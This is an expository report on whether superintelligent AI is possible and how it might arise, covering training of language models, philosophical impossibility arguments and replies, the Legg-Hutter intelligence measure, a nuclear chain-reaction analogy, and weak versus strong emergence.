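# Whether superintelligent AI could emerge, and by what mechanism

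## What is being asked, and how present AI systems are made

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has only recently had any connection with machines that engineers know how to make. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes human-level AI as a concrete target of many of the largest AI organisations for the coming decade and discusses what might come after it.

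This report addresses two open questions: whether a superintelligent system could exist, and what process would create it. An argument can settle whether such a system could exist without explaining how it would be created.

### What would count as superintelligence

The statistician Irving John Good gave an early definition of superintelligence in 1965. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design still better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence" with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Wikipedia reports that he defines it as any intellect whose cognitive performance goes far beyond that of humans in "virtually all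 domains of interest".

These definitions require breadth because computers have long outdone people in narrow fields, from arithmetic to chess, as Wilks (2019) points out in a lecture discussing another of Bostrom's wordings. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, takes a position on a Go board and returns a legal move. It has no means of taking in a contract or a patient's symptoms. Its strength at Go is superhuman but carries over to nothing else. A collection of such programs, one for each known field, would still be unable to do any task for which nobody had written a program.

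Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold for superintelligence than Good did. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence above what large, well-coordinated groups of experts can do on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligent system would reliably outperform that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because human ability grows with human tools, and without a cut-off the experts could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem.

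The definitions therefore do not cover quite the same machines. A system that outperformed every mathematician, lawyer and chemist individually would meet Good's standard. It could still fall short of the standard in *From AGI to ASI*, because a research field of twenty thousand people can do work that no single member could. But Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies running in parallel, so a system might meet their standard through the number of its copies as well as the quality of each. A system that worked at expert level in everything, and no higher, would fall in the wide range between the median person and the large expert group.

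### How a current model is made

The best-known AI systems of 2026 are built around neural networks that began by learning to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large model has billions or trillions of them. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. It combines these numbers with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

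Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, changes that. A computer takes a passage from a huge collection of text, runs the network on it, and compares the network's probabilities with the token that really follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The average penalty is the loss:

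loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. A procedure with the name backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and each weight moves slightly in the direction that lowers it. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. No person adjusts a weight by hand. To see how well a model predicts in general, developers measure its loss on text that they kept out of the training.

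OpenAI published a series of such measurements in November 2026, using its own internal code as the test text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model underneath the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token (strictly, a geometric mean) rose from about 37 per cent for the first of these models to about 47 per cent for the last. That change looks small compared with the gain in ability, from fluent conversation to research mathematics. Loss figures are hard to compare between companies because they use different test texts. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, but it cannot reach zero, because that would require predicting every token with certainty.

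A pretrained network continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions, because both patterns occur in what people write. Post-training makes it useful. Developers first train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming exercise with automatic tests. Each attempt receives a score, and the weights change so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Post-training used to be a small addition to pretraining, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year it has started to match and overtake pretraining in computing power used.

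After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but what a model can do also depends on how it is run. A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which developers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Models can also sample several attempts and search among them, look things up, or run programs. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises ability without lowering the loss, so a pretrained network's loss doesn't fully measure what the finished system can do.

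Programmers specify how a neural network learns from data, but they do not write its abilities into it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example that programmers never enter a fact such as "apples grow on trees" or a rule about which verbs need an object, though trained models pick up both. A new model's abilities are "discovered, not designed", in a phrase that CSET borrows, and developers discover them by testing. In post-training, developers do choose which tasks to reward, but not how the network comes to perform them. OpenAI acknowledges that, for its own series of models, nobody could tell in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular values of the loss. CSET calls every ability of a neural network "emergent" in this sense, though the word also has a narrower and disputed use.

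The question about mechanism is unusual because developers know the training procedure completely, having written it, but mostly cannot explain the steps by which it produces a particular ability. An engineer can give that kind of explanation for the parts of a car.

### Four different claims

Claims of four kinds are easy to confuse when the thing in question does not exist yet.

- It is conceivable: someone can describe it without contradiction.
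- It is possible: the laws of nature, and the materials that the world contains, allow it.
- There is a how-possibly account: someone has described a process that could produce it, without showing that this process does so or will.
- There is a how-actually account: evidence shows that a particular process produces it, under which conditions and in what amounts.

A how-actually account of superintelligent AI would also show that it is conceivable and possible. The reverse inference isn't guaranteed, since people have conceived of many things, such as perpetual motion, that turned out to be impossible.

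The philosopher William Dray introduced the term "how-possibly" in 1957, arguing against the view that an explanation must show why a thing had to happen. *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (Pearson 2018) recounts his idea that people sometimes want an explanation because an event seemed impossible, and that the explanation succeeds once it can "rebut the presumption that it could not have happened". Dray considered such an explanation complete. Robert Brandon, writing about evolution in 1990, took the now more common view that it is an unfinished how-actually explanation that still lacks enough evidence. A sound how-possibly account may settle the argument with someone who holds that no machine could ever outthink people, but it only begins to show whether superintelligence will arrive, and by what means.

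In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) set out what a complete description of a mechanism requires in neuroscience and molecular biology, and suspected that their account would apply to many other sciences. They define a mechanism as things and their activities, organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. If the stages are A → B → C, a complete description explains both arrows: how A produces B, and how B produces C. If nobody can say how one stage produces the next, the description has a gap, and they call it a mechanism sketch.

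An account of a mechanism can fill its gaps with plausible parts and still be wrong. In 1954 James Watson adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow and proposed that amino acids fall into shaped holes along a strand of RNA, which would put them in the right order to form a protein. The proposal named parts and activities that could produce this order, and it agreed with the evidence of the day. Biologists then found that the RNA where cells assemble proteins hardly varies from species to species, even where the DNA differs greatly. Holes that similar could hardly have produced the different proteins those species make.

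Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, adds a warning about "filler terms", words that stand in for a missing step in an explanation. If "encode", for example, stands for an unknown process and people forget this, they have only an illusion of understanding. "Emerges" can be used the same way in sentences about AI. Craver also expects an explanation to cover failures. An explanation of nerve impulses, for instance, should show why they stop when a poison blocks the flow of sodium into the cell.

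Accurate prediction does not meet this standard either. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced the nerve impulse in fine detail, but they insisted that this success was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. They thought equations of a quite different form would probably have fitted as well. A formula that forecasts the next model's loss would likewise be little or no evidence for a particular mechanism. The general requirement, according to Craver's 2007 book, is that explanations explain by conveying "how things work" (quoted in Franklin-Hall 2016, *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*).

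### The nuclear chain reaction

For the release of nuclear energy, all four claims became true at different times, and the people involved left a good record. Nobody doubted that it was conceivable, since H. G. Wells had already described it in fiction.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 while crossing a London street. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* gives his recollection. If neutrons could split an element, and it gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. The number of neutrons would double each round, so one neutron would lead to about 10²⁴ after 80 rounds.

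This how-possibly account was incomplete, because "an element" stood for a part that Szilard could not name and did not know how to look for. He suspected beryllium, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Later he turned to indium, which had more radioactive forms than expected after bombardment with neutrons. Two weeks of experiments explained the anomaly without any atoms splitting, and he then abandoned the idea, according to his own account in *America 1938 through November 1940*. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application.

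That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported from Berlin that they had found barium in uranium after bombarding it with neutrons. Barium is about 98 atomic mass units lighter than uranium, whereas the products of similar experiments had differed by only one or two. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch concluded that the uranium atom had split roughly in half. The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) adds that Enrico Fermi had split uranium in his own laboratory in 1934, but for about five years neither he nor anyone else realised it. A chain reaction was therefore still possible when Szilard gave up on the idea, and his failures with particular elements were very weak evidence against it.

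The discovery of fission did not settle whether a chain reaction was possible, because nobody knew whether fission released neutrons. Fermi called that a remote possibility and, when a colleague pressed him, put it at ten per cent. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn found by experiment that uranium released about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Fermi's group and a French group independently reached the same result. Uranium was therefore the element missing from Szilard's 1933 sketch of a chain reaction.

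It still took more than three years to get a reactor. In a real block of material, some neutrons escape and impurities capture others, so a chain reaction depends on how many are left to cause more fission. Physicists express this as a reproduction factor, k, which the Nuclear Museum defines as the average number of neutrons from fission that will cause another reaction. The reaction sustains itself if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. When the measurements of k started in July 1941, nobody knew whether any arrangement of uranium would bring it above 1. Fermi and Szilard had earlier thought they had shown that uranium and water would work, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake. They settled on graphite to slow the neutrons down. The team then built piles too small to sustain a reaction and used measurements from them to choose the full design.

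On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, the full pile reached a k of 1.0006. At that value the neutrons need more than 1,100 rounds to double, and at 0.9994 they would have died away. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* puts the pile's output at about half a watt. It ran for 28 minutes, until Fermi ordered a control rod back in and the reaction stopped. The physicists had a how-actually account of the reaction, because they could name the parts and the amounts (almost 400 tons of graphite with about 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide), say when the reaction would not happen, and use that knowledge to stop it.

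This story offers only limited encouragement. Its how-possibly account proved correct, but Watson's holes, which looked respectable in 1954, did not. More importantly for AI, the physicists knew which number determined the answer, knew its critical value, and could measure it on small piles before they built the large one. AI developers can measure loss too, but no one has shown which value of it, if any, would mean superintelligence. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once its loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but says it does not know what they will be.

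### Where the proposed routes start

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more training with more computing power and data, methods that depart from present ones, many AI systems working together, and AI systems that improve AI. The routes can be followed at the same time, and progress along one may speed up another.

All of them would start from something close to the systems of December 2026, which already outperform people at many tasks. Besides the year's results in mathematics, AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and has found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues still judge current models not general enough to count as AGI. They report fairly broad agreement among researchers that current methods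 need additions to reach AGI, such as a way for models to keep learning after training.

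## Whether a machine more intelligent than people is possible

Being able to imagine a machine more intelligent than everyone is weak evidence that one could exist, because some machines that can be described precisely are impossible. One example is a program that correctly determines whether any other program, given a particular input, will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that uses the checker to examine itself and then does the opposite of the verdict, looping for ever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. Alan Turing published the essentials of this argument in 1936.

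Stephen Yablo argued in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993) that conceiving of something requires imagining a situation in which it is true, not just failing to notice a contradiction. Someone who imagines a computer printing out a number that every mathematician hails as a counterexample to a famous conjecture hasn't imagined a counterexample, because they haven't imagined the number itself. Most pictures of superintelligence are incomplete in the same way, since they include the cures and theorems the machine produces but not the thinking that produces them.

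David Chalmers's *Does Conceivability Entail Possibility?* (2002) distinguishes what seems conceivable at first from what would remain conceivable after ideal reflection. The program-checker is conceivable only in the first sense. Nobody has worked out a superintelligent machine in enough detail to tell whether it is conceivable in the second. Even if it were, that would not show that the laws of nature permit one, so a better argument has to start from something that exists.

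### From the brain to human-level AI

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from the human brain. He defines human-level AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" as a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He argues that there will be human-level AI, that AI+ will follow, and that AI+ will lead to superintelligence by designing its own successors. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for the second, and says he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years of 2010.

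Chalmers's published article defines these terms, although a critic who heard him present the argument as a talk complained, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that he refused to define any of them. The article's definitions assume that some measure of intelligence can rank any two systems, which many psychologists would dispute even for two people.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first step. One, the emulation argument, has three premises, each of which has had opponents: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate that machine, and an emulation would be a human-level AI. He uses "machine" to mean a system of parts that interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behaviour.

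The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 to argue that no computer could match a human mind. For any set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "these rules do not prove G". If the rules are consistent, they cannot prove G, so G is true. A computer that proves theorems follows fixed rules, so if those rules are consistent, there is a G that it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a person can see that G is true and so is not that computer, and that the same reasoning applies to every other computer.

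The weak point is the phrase "if the rules are consistent". A person can know that G is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows how to check this for rules rich enough to match a human mathematician. A person can show that G is true if the rules are consistent, but the computer can prove that too. Chalmers also replies to Penrose, who thinks the brain is a physical system that exploits quantum processes no computer can reproduce. If so, engineers might build a device that exploits the same processes, and it would be an artificial intelligence without being a computer. Gödel's theorem does limit machines, and Genewein and colleagues list it among the limits on any superintelligence, but Lucas and Penrose did not show that people escape this limit, as their argument requires.

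In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a computer could not emulate the brain. They describe the brain as a complex system, meaning that its parts behave differently in different contexts and its past behavior is not a reliable guide to its future behavior. They hold that mathematics cannot model such a system well enough to predict it, and that computers can only run mathematical models, so no computer will equal human intelligence.

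Landgrebe and Smith have a point about prediction. Forecasters cannot compute the weather for a particular day three months ahead, and a brain emulation would hardly predict what a particular person will think next Tuesday. But an emulation would only have to behave like a brain, just as a weather model can produce realistic storms after it stops matching the actual weather. It is also doubtful that building intelligence requires a model of it. Evolution produced intelligent animals without a model of anything, and the developers of language models did not begin with a mathematical theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language, which is hard to maintain now that machines hold long conversations on almost any subject.

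The emulation premise is shaky as an engineering forecast, though. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but for decades afterwards nobody could turn it into a simulation that behaved like the worm.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block doubted the last premise because they thought a perfect emulation might produce all the right behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. A drug designed by a machine could work even if the machine understood nothing. The remaining objection is that something non-physical may steer the brain, in which case the brain is not a machine. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, finds little evidence for this version of it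 but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), examined a selection effect that weakens this inference. Suppose that intelligent life arises on only one suitable planet in a trillion trillion. In a large enough universe it still arises somewhere, and any creature able to wonder about its origins lives on one of those rare planets. That creature would see that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, whether or not intelligence evolves easily. How much we can learn from this observation about how hard intelligence is to evolve therefore depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

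Some evidence suffers less from this effect. Octopuses and crows solve problems, and the ancestor that octopuses share with humans had at most a very simple nervous system. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so octopus intelligence suggests that evolution can reach that stage without extraordinary luck. As far as anyone knows, clever animals evolved into scientists only once, and the selection effect applies fully to that step.

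But the selection effect concerns only how hard intelligence is to produce. The human brain is about 1.4 kilograms of tissue running on roughly 20 watts. Unless something non-physical is at work in it, its existence shows that matter can be arranged to think at the human level, even if the brain evolved only through great luck. Engineers who understood the arrangement could copy it without needing the same luck.

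### A theorem about learning

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is a form of computation. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that training a machine on data cannot, in practice, produce a human-like or human-level mind. They compare such a mind to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a flying pig, which is possible in principle but useless to plan for.

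They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for, with no errors in them, and can use any learning method, present or future. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with something a person did in it. For every situation there is a set *B_s* of human-like behaviours, drawn from the set *B* of all possible behaviours. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, such that

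Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If ten behaviours out of a thousand are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method need not work every time, but its chance of success must meet the same kind of lower limit. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made these requirements very weak, reasoning that if the easy version of the task is infeasible, the real one must be even harder.

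"Infeasible" has a technical meaning here. Computer scientists call a problem tractable, or feasible, if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while an exponential method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle gives examples of bit strings, each with a yes-or-no answer, and guarantees that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for all those problems.

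Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the examples from the puzzle, test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program does clearly better than a coin toss, the first case holds. Otherwise, the second does. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if no method can do that, she doesn't have a fast learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", whose behaviour differs from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks.

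The flaw is that the story and the proof use different kinds of examples. The story's examples are records of human behaviour, while the proof's can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, because the puzzle might use any such pattern. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the two are very different. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs have a structure that random dots lack. A pattern produced by a cryptographic scrambling function may be impossible to learn, but nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything like it. The proof establishes that no fast method learns every pattern, which leaves open the possibility that a fast method learns the human one.

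Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Every step still holds, so the proof would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although machines have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Guerzhoy also considers how the proof might be repaired. People can follow many procedures with pen and paper, so some part of human behaviour may be unlearnable. An obvious example is encrypting a message with a secret, random key, since no amount of data would let a machine predict the result. But failing to predict it hardly counts as a lack of intelligence. A repaired proof would have to identify a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning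 method to find some patterns more readily than others. For example, networks designed for images learn images well because their structure suits the task. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable, but this is enough to defeat the theorem as an argument against human-level AI.

Even a repaired theorem would leave much of this question open. Ingenia's program is judged by how closely it matches what people do, but a superintelligent machine would often do something better that no person would think of. Ingenia also learns only from behaviour, while an engineer who scanned a brain would have information that she lacks.

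In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a result that might seem to change the theorem's standing. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the problem 3-SAT must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with *n*, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. The AI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Aaronson (2026) describes it, grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the version checked by the proof-checking program Lean has a slightly weaker time bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

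The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues assumes only that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that makes random choices. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial, so it doesn't contradict that assumption or settle the P versus NP problem, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* also explains. The algorithm also makes little practical difference. With a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from a million to about 270,000, and the computation is still far beyond any computer.

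The refutation weakens any argument that treats NP-hard as exponentially slow. It also shows that a conjecture about hardness can stand for 25 years and support a large literature, yet be false. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Ryan Williams, an MIT computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Guerzhoy's objection is the more serious problem for van Rooij and colleagues, and it would hold whether or not P equals NP.

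### Room above the human level

Chalmers calls a method of creating AI extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, then by definition improving it will produce AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than people. The argument therefore depends on whether the method that first reaches human level is extendible.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method does not produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it more skilfully does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more likely to be extendible,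 since people nearly always find ways to improve a program or learning algorithm once they have one that works. He suggests that if emulation came first, emulated researchers on fast hardware could search for an extendible method.

One objection is that humans may already be at the top of the scale of intelligence, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards. Chalmers finds this implausible but cannot rule it out. It would be a strange coincidence, because evolution never selected brains for mathematics or chemistry, and it had to build them from cells that fire at most several hundred times a second and fit them into a skull that could pass through a birth canal. A more serious possibility for machine learning is that a method might reach human level by imitating people and then have nobody better to imitate.

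Genewein and colleagues give more specific reasons to think that intelligence above the human level is possible, based on differences between computers and brains that widen as computers improve. The simplest difference is speed. If a program worked a hundred times faster than an expert, it would finish ten years of the expert's work in about five weeks. Developers can also use extra computing power to run many lines of thought at once. A current language model can take in several books in seconds, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's.

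Copying may matter more. Every new surgeon has to train for many years, but the owners of a digital system can duplicate it exactly, with everything it has learned. They can also pause the copies, restore them from a backup or move them to better hardware. The copies can pool their experience too. If a thousand identical networks each practise a different task, their developers can average the resulting changes to the weights, so that every network learns something from all thousand. People have to pass on what they know through speech, writing and demonstration, which are slow and lose much of the information.

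These advantages multiply an existing ability. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. For a similar reason, Chalmers does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence. Genewein and colleagues base their threshold for superintelligence on results, so speed and numbers do count towards it.

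Brains also have some advantages over machines. Analogue hardware like theirs could in principle use less energy than digital hardware. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks people benefit from communicating slowly. They can take in and pass on far less than they process internally, so they have to build compact models of the world and of each other. A machine without that limit might never form such abstractions, or might form very different ones. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of these abstractions, but nobody knows whether it gives them enough.

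Physics sets limits on any intelligence. Signals travel no faster than light, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and an experiment on a slow-growing organism has to wait for the organism to grow. None of these limits falls at the human level. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They also warn that a list of physical limits helps little in deciding whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as stop people from ageing.

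### A scale with a top

Both Chalmers's argument and the idea of room above the human level need a way to compare very different minds. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked on *From AGI to ASI*, proposed one in *Universal Intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and μ is an environment, a world with a rule for giving rewards. The sum includes every environment a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

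Because the sum covers every environment, a specialist such as AlphaGo scores badly, and an agent that learned moderately well in many simple environments would score much higher. The formula doesn't refer to people, so the human level has no special status in it.

Hutter had already described an agent, called AIXI, that by construction gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world, weighted by simplicity as in the formula. After each observation it updates the weights by Bayes's rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation badly lose weight. It then calculates the total future reward to expect from each available action, averaged over the remaining hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest total. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an informative action tends to raise its expected reward when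 it is unsure which world it is in. Once it is sure enough, it stops experimenting. No agent does better than AIXI on the weighted average, though a specialist may do better in a particular world.

No computer can run AIXI. To weigh every program correctly, a computer would have to determine which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever without one, and no computer can do this for every program. Programmers have written approximations of AIXI that improve with more computing power. The brute-force ones need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains, and Genewein and colleagues describe all the approximations as still impractical.

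Critics point out that the measure's weights depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length, and that its average over all computable worlds includes many that nobody cares about. The formula also ignores the resources an agent uses, so an agent that burned a galaxy's worth of energy on each decision would score no lower. Muehlhauser (2012) prefers a definition from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that divides an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. The human brain looks much harder to beat on that definition, because it runs on 20 watts.

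The Legg-Hutter measure therefore gives "more intelligent than people" a clear meaning, but it gives less support to the claim that such a machine could exist. No physical device can run AIXI, the ideal agent, so AIXI does not prove that a physical device can outdo people. The score is also incomputable, so nobody can calculate where people fall on the scale. Genewein and colleagues regard pretraining, which rewards a network for predicting a huge variety of data, as a limited approximation of the prediction that AIXI performs over all programs. They take this as some reason to think that present methods could achieve a great deal, but describe the arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

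The human brain is the main evidence that a machine could match human intelligence, because it shows that physical processes can produce intelligence at that level unless a strong form of dualism is true. The argument that machines could surpass people is less direct but still good. Human intelligence would be the upper limit only if computers gained nothing from speed, memory or copying, and evolution had happened to stop at the best design available. The impossibility arguments of Lucas and Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues do not overturn this case.

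However, an engineer could not build a machine from these arguments. Emulation would require knowing which details of nerve cells matter and having a way to measure them in a whole brain. Artificial evolution would require a simulated world and a test of success that together led to general intelligence, and because of the selection effect, the amount of computing needed is unknown. Chalmers considers direct programming unlikely to succeed and does not choose among the other methods. His argument about extension applies to whichever method works first, so it is no help in deciding which to try.

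## What emergence means and what it explains

People often say that superintelligence will "emerge" from neural networks once they are large enough. Scientists and philosophers use that word in several senses. In some, calling an ability emergent makes a definite claim about how it comes about, while in others it mostly admits that nobody knows.

### Weak and strong emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system whose many parts change from one moment to the next according to a rule. He calls a feature of the whole system weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule and the starting conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule step by step to see what happens.

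Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It is played on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell stays alive if it has two or three living neighbours, and otherwise dies. The R pentomino, a starting pattern of only five living cells, spreads irregularly and throws off small patterns that travel across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run the game. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

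Everything in the Game of Life follows from its rule, so the source of its patterns is no mystery. According to Bedau, even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to go through the steps, so the need for simulation isn't a human weakness. People can build a general-purpose computer out of patterns in the game, so Turing's result about programs that stop or run for ever applies to it too. No method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle.

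Strong emergence is a much more radical idea. Chalmers distinguished it from the weak kind in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) and *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle. There would then have to be extra fundamental laws connecting the parts with the whole. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that science needs it.

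Superintelligence requires only weak emergence, because it is defined by what a system can do. Everything a computer does follows from its program, its weights, its input and any random numbers it uses, so someone with enough patience could derive each answer by working through the arithmetic. Chalmers lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level behaviour can be deduced, perhaps with great difficulty. If consciousness is strongly emergent, it is still an open question whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious, but its answers would be the same either way.

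Training a network also looks weakly emergent. The training procedure is the rule, and the data and the random initial weights are the starting conditions. So far, developers learn what a large model can do by training and testing it. But Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exists, not just that nobody has found one. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a related objection, that his notion describes what people can know rather than how the world is.

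Even a weakly emergent feature can be predictable. Bedau points out that someone who runs the Game of Life from many random starting patterns can measure how often a travelling pattern quickly appears. This frequency is a small statistical law that holds for new random patterns, although nobody derived it from the game's rule. Similarly, developers can forecast some properties of a larger model from regularities among smaller ones.

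### Why knowing the rules is not enough

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) gives the classic argument that new properties appear as systems grow. He accepts that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denies that scientists can therefore work out from those laws what large collections of particles will do.

One of Anderson's examples is a series of molecules. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen slip through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy flips at a tenth of that rate. When Anderson wrote, nobody had seen a still heavier one flip, though theory implied that it would. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. The laws are the same in every case and favour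 neither orientation, but the larger molecule keeps a fixed shape that the smaller one doesn't have. Physicists call this a broken symmetry.

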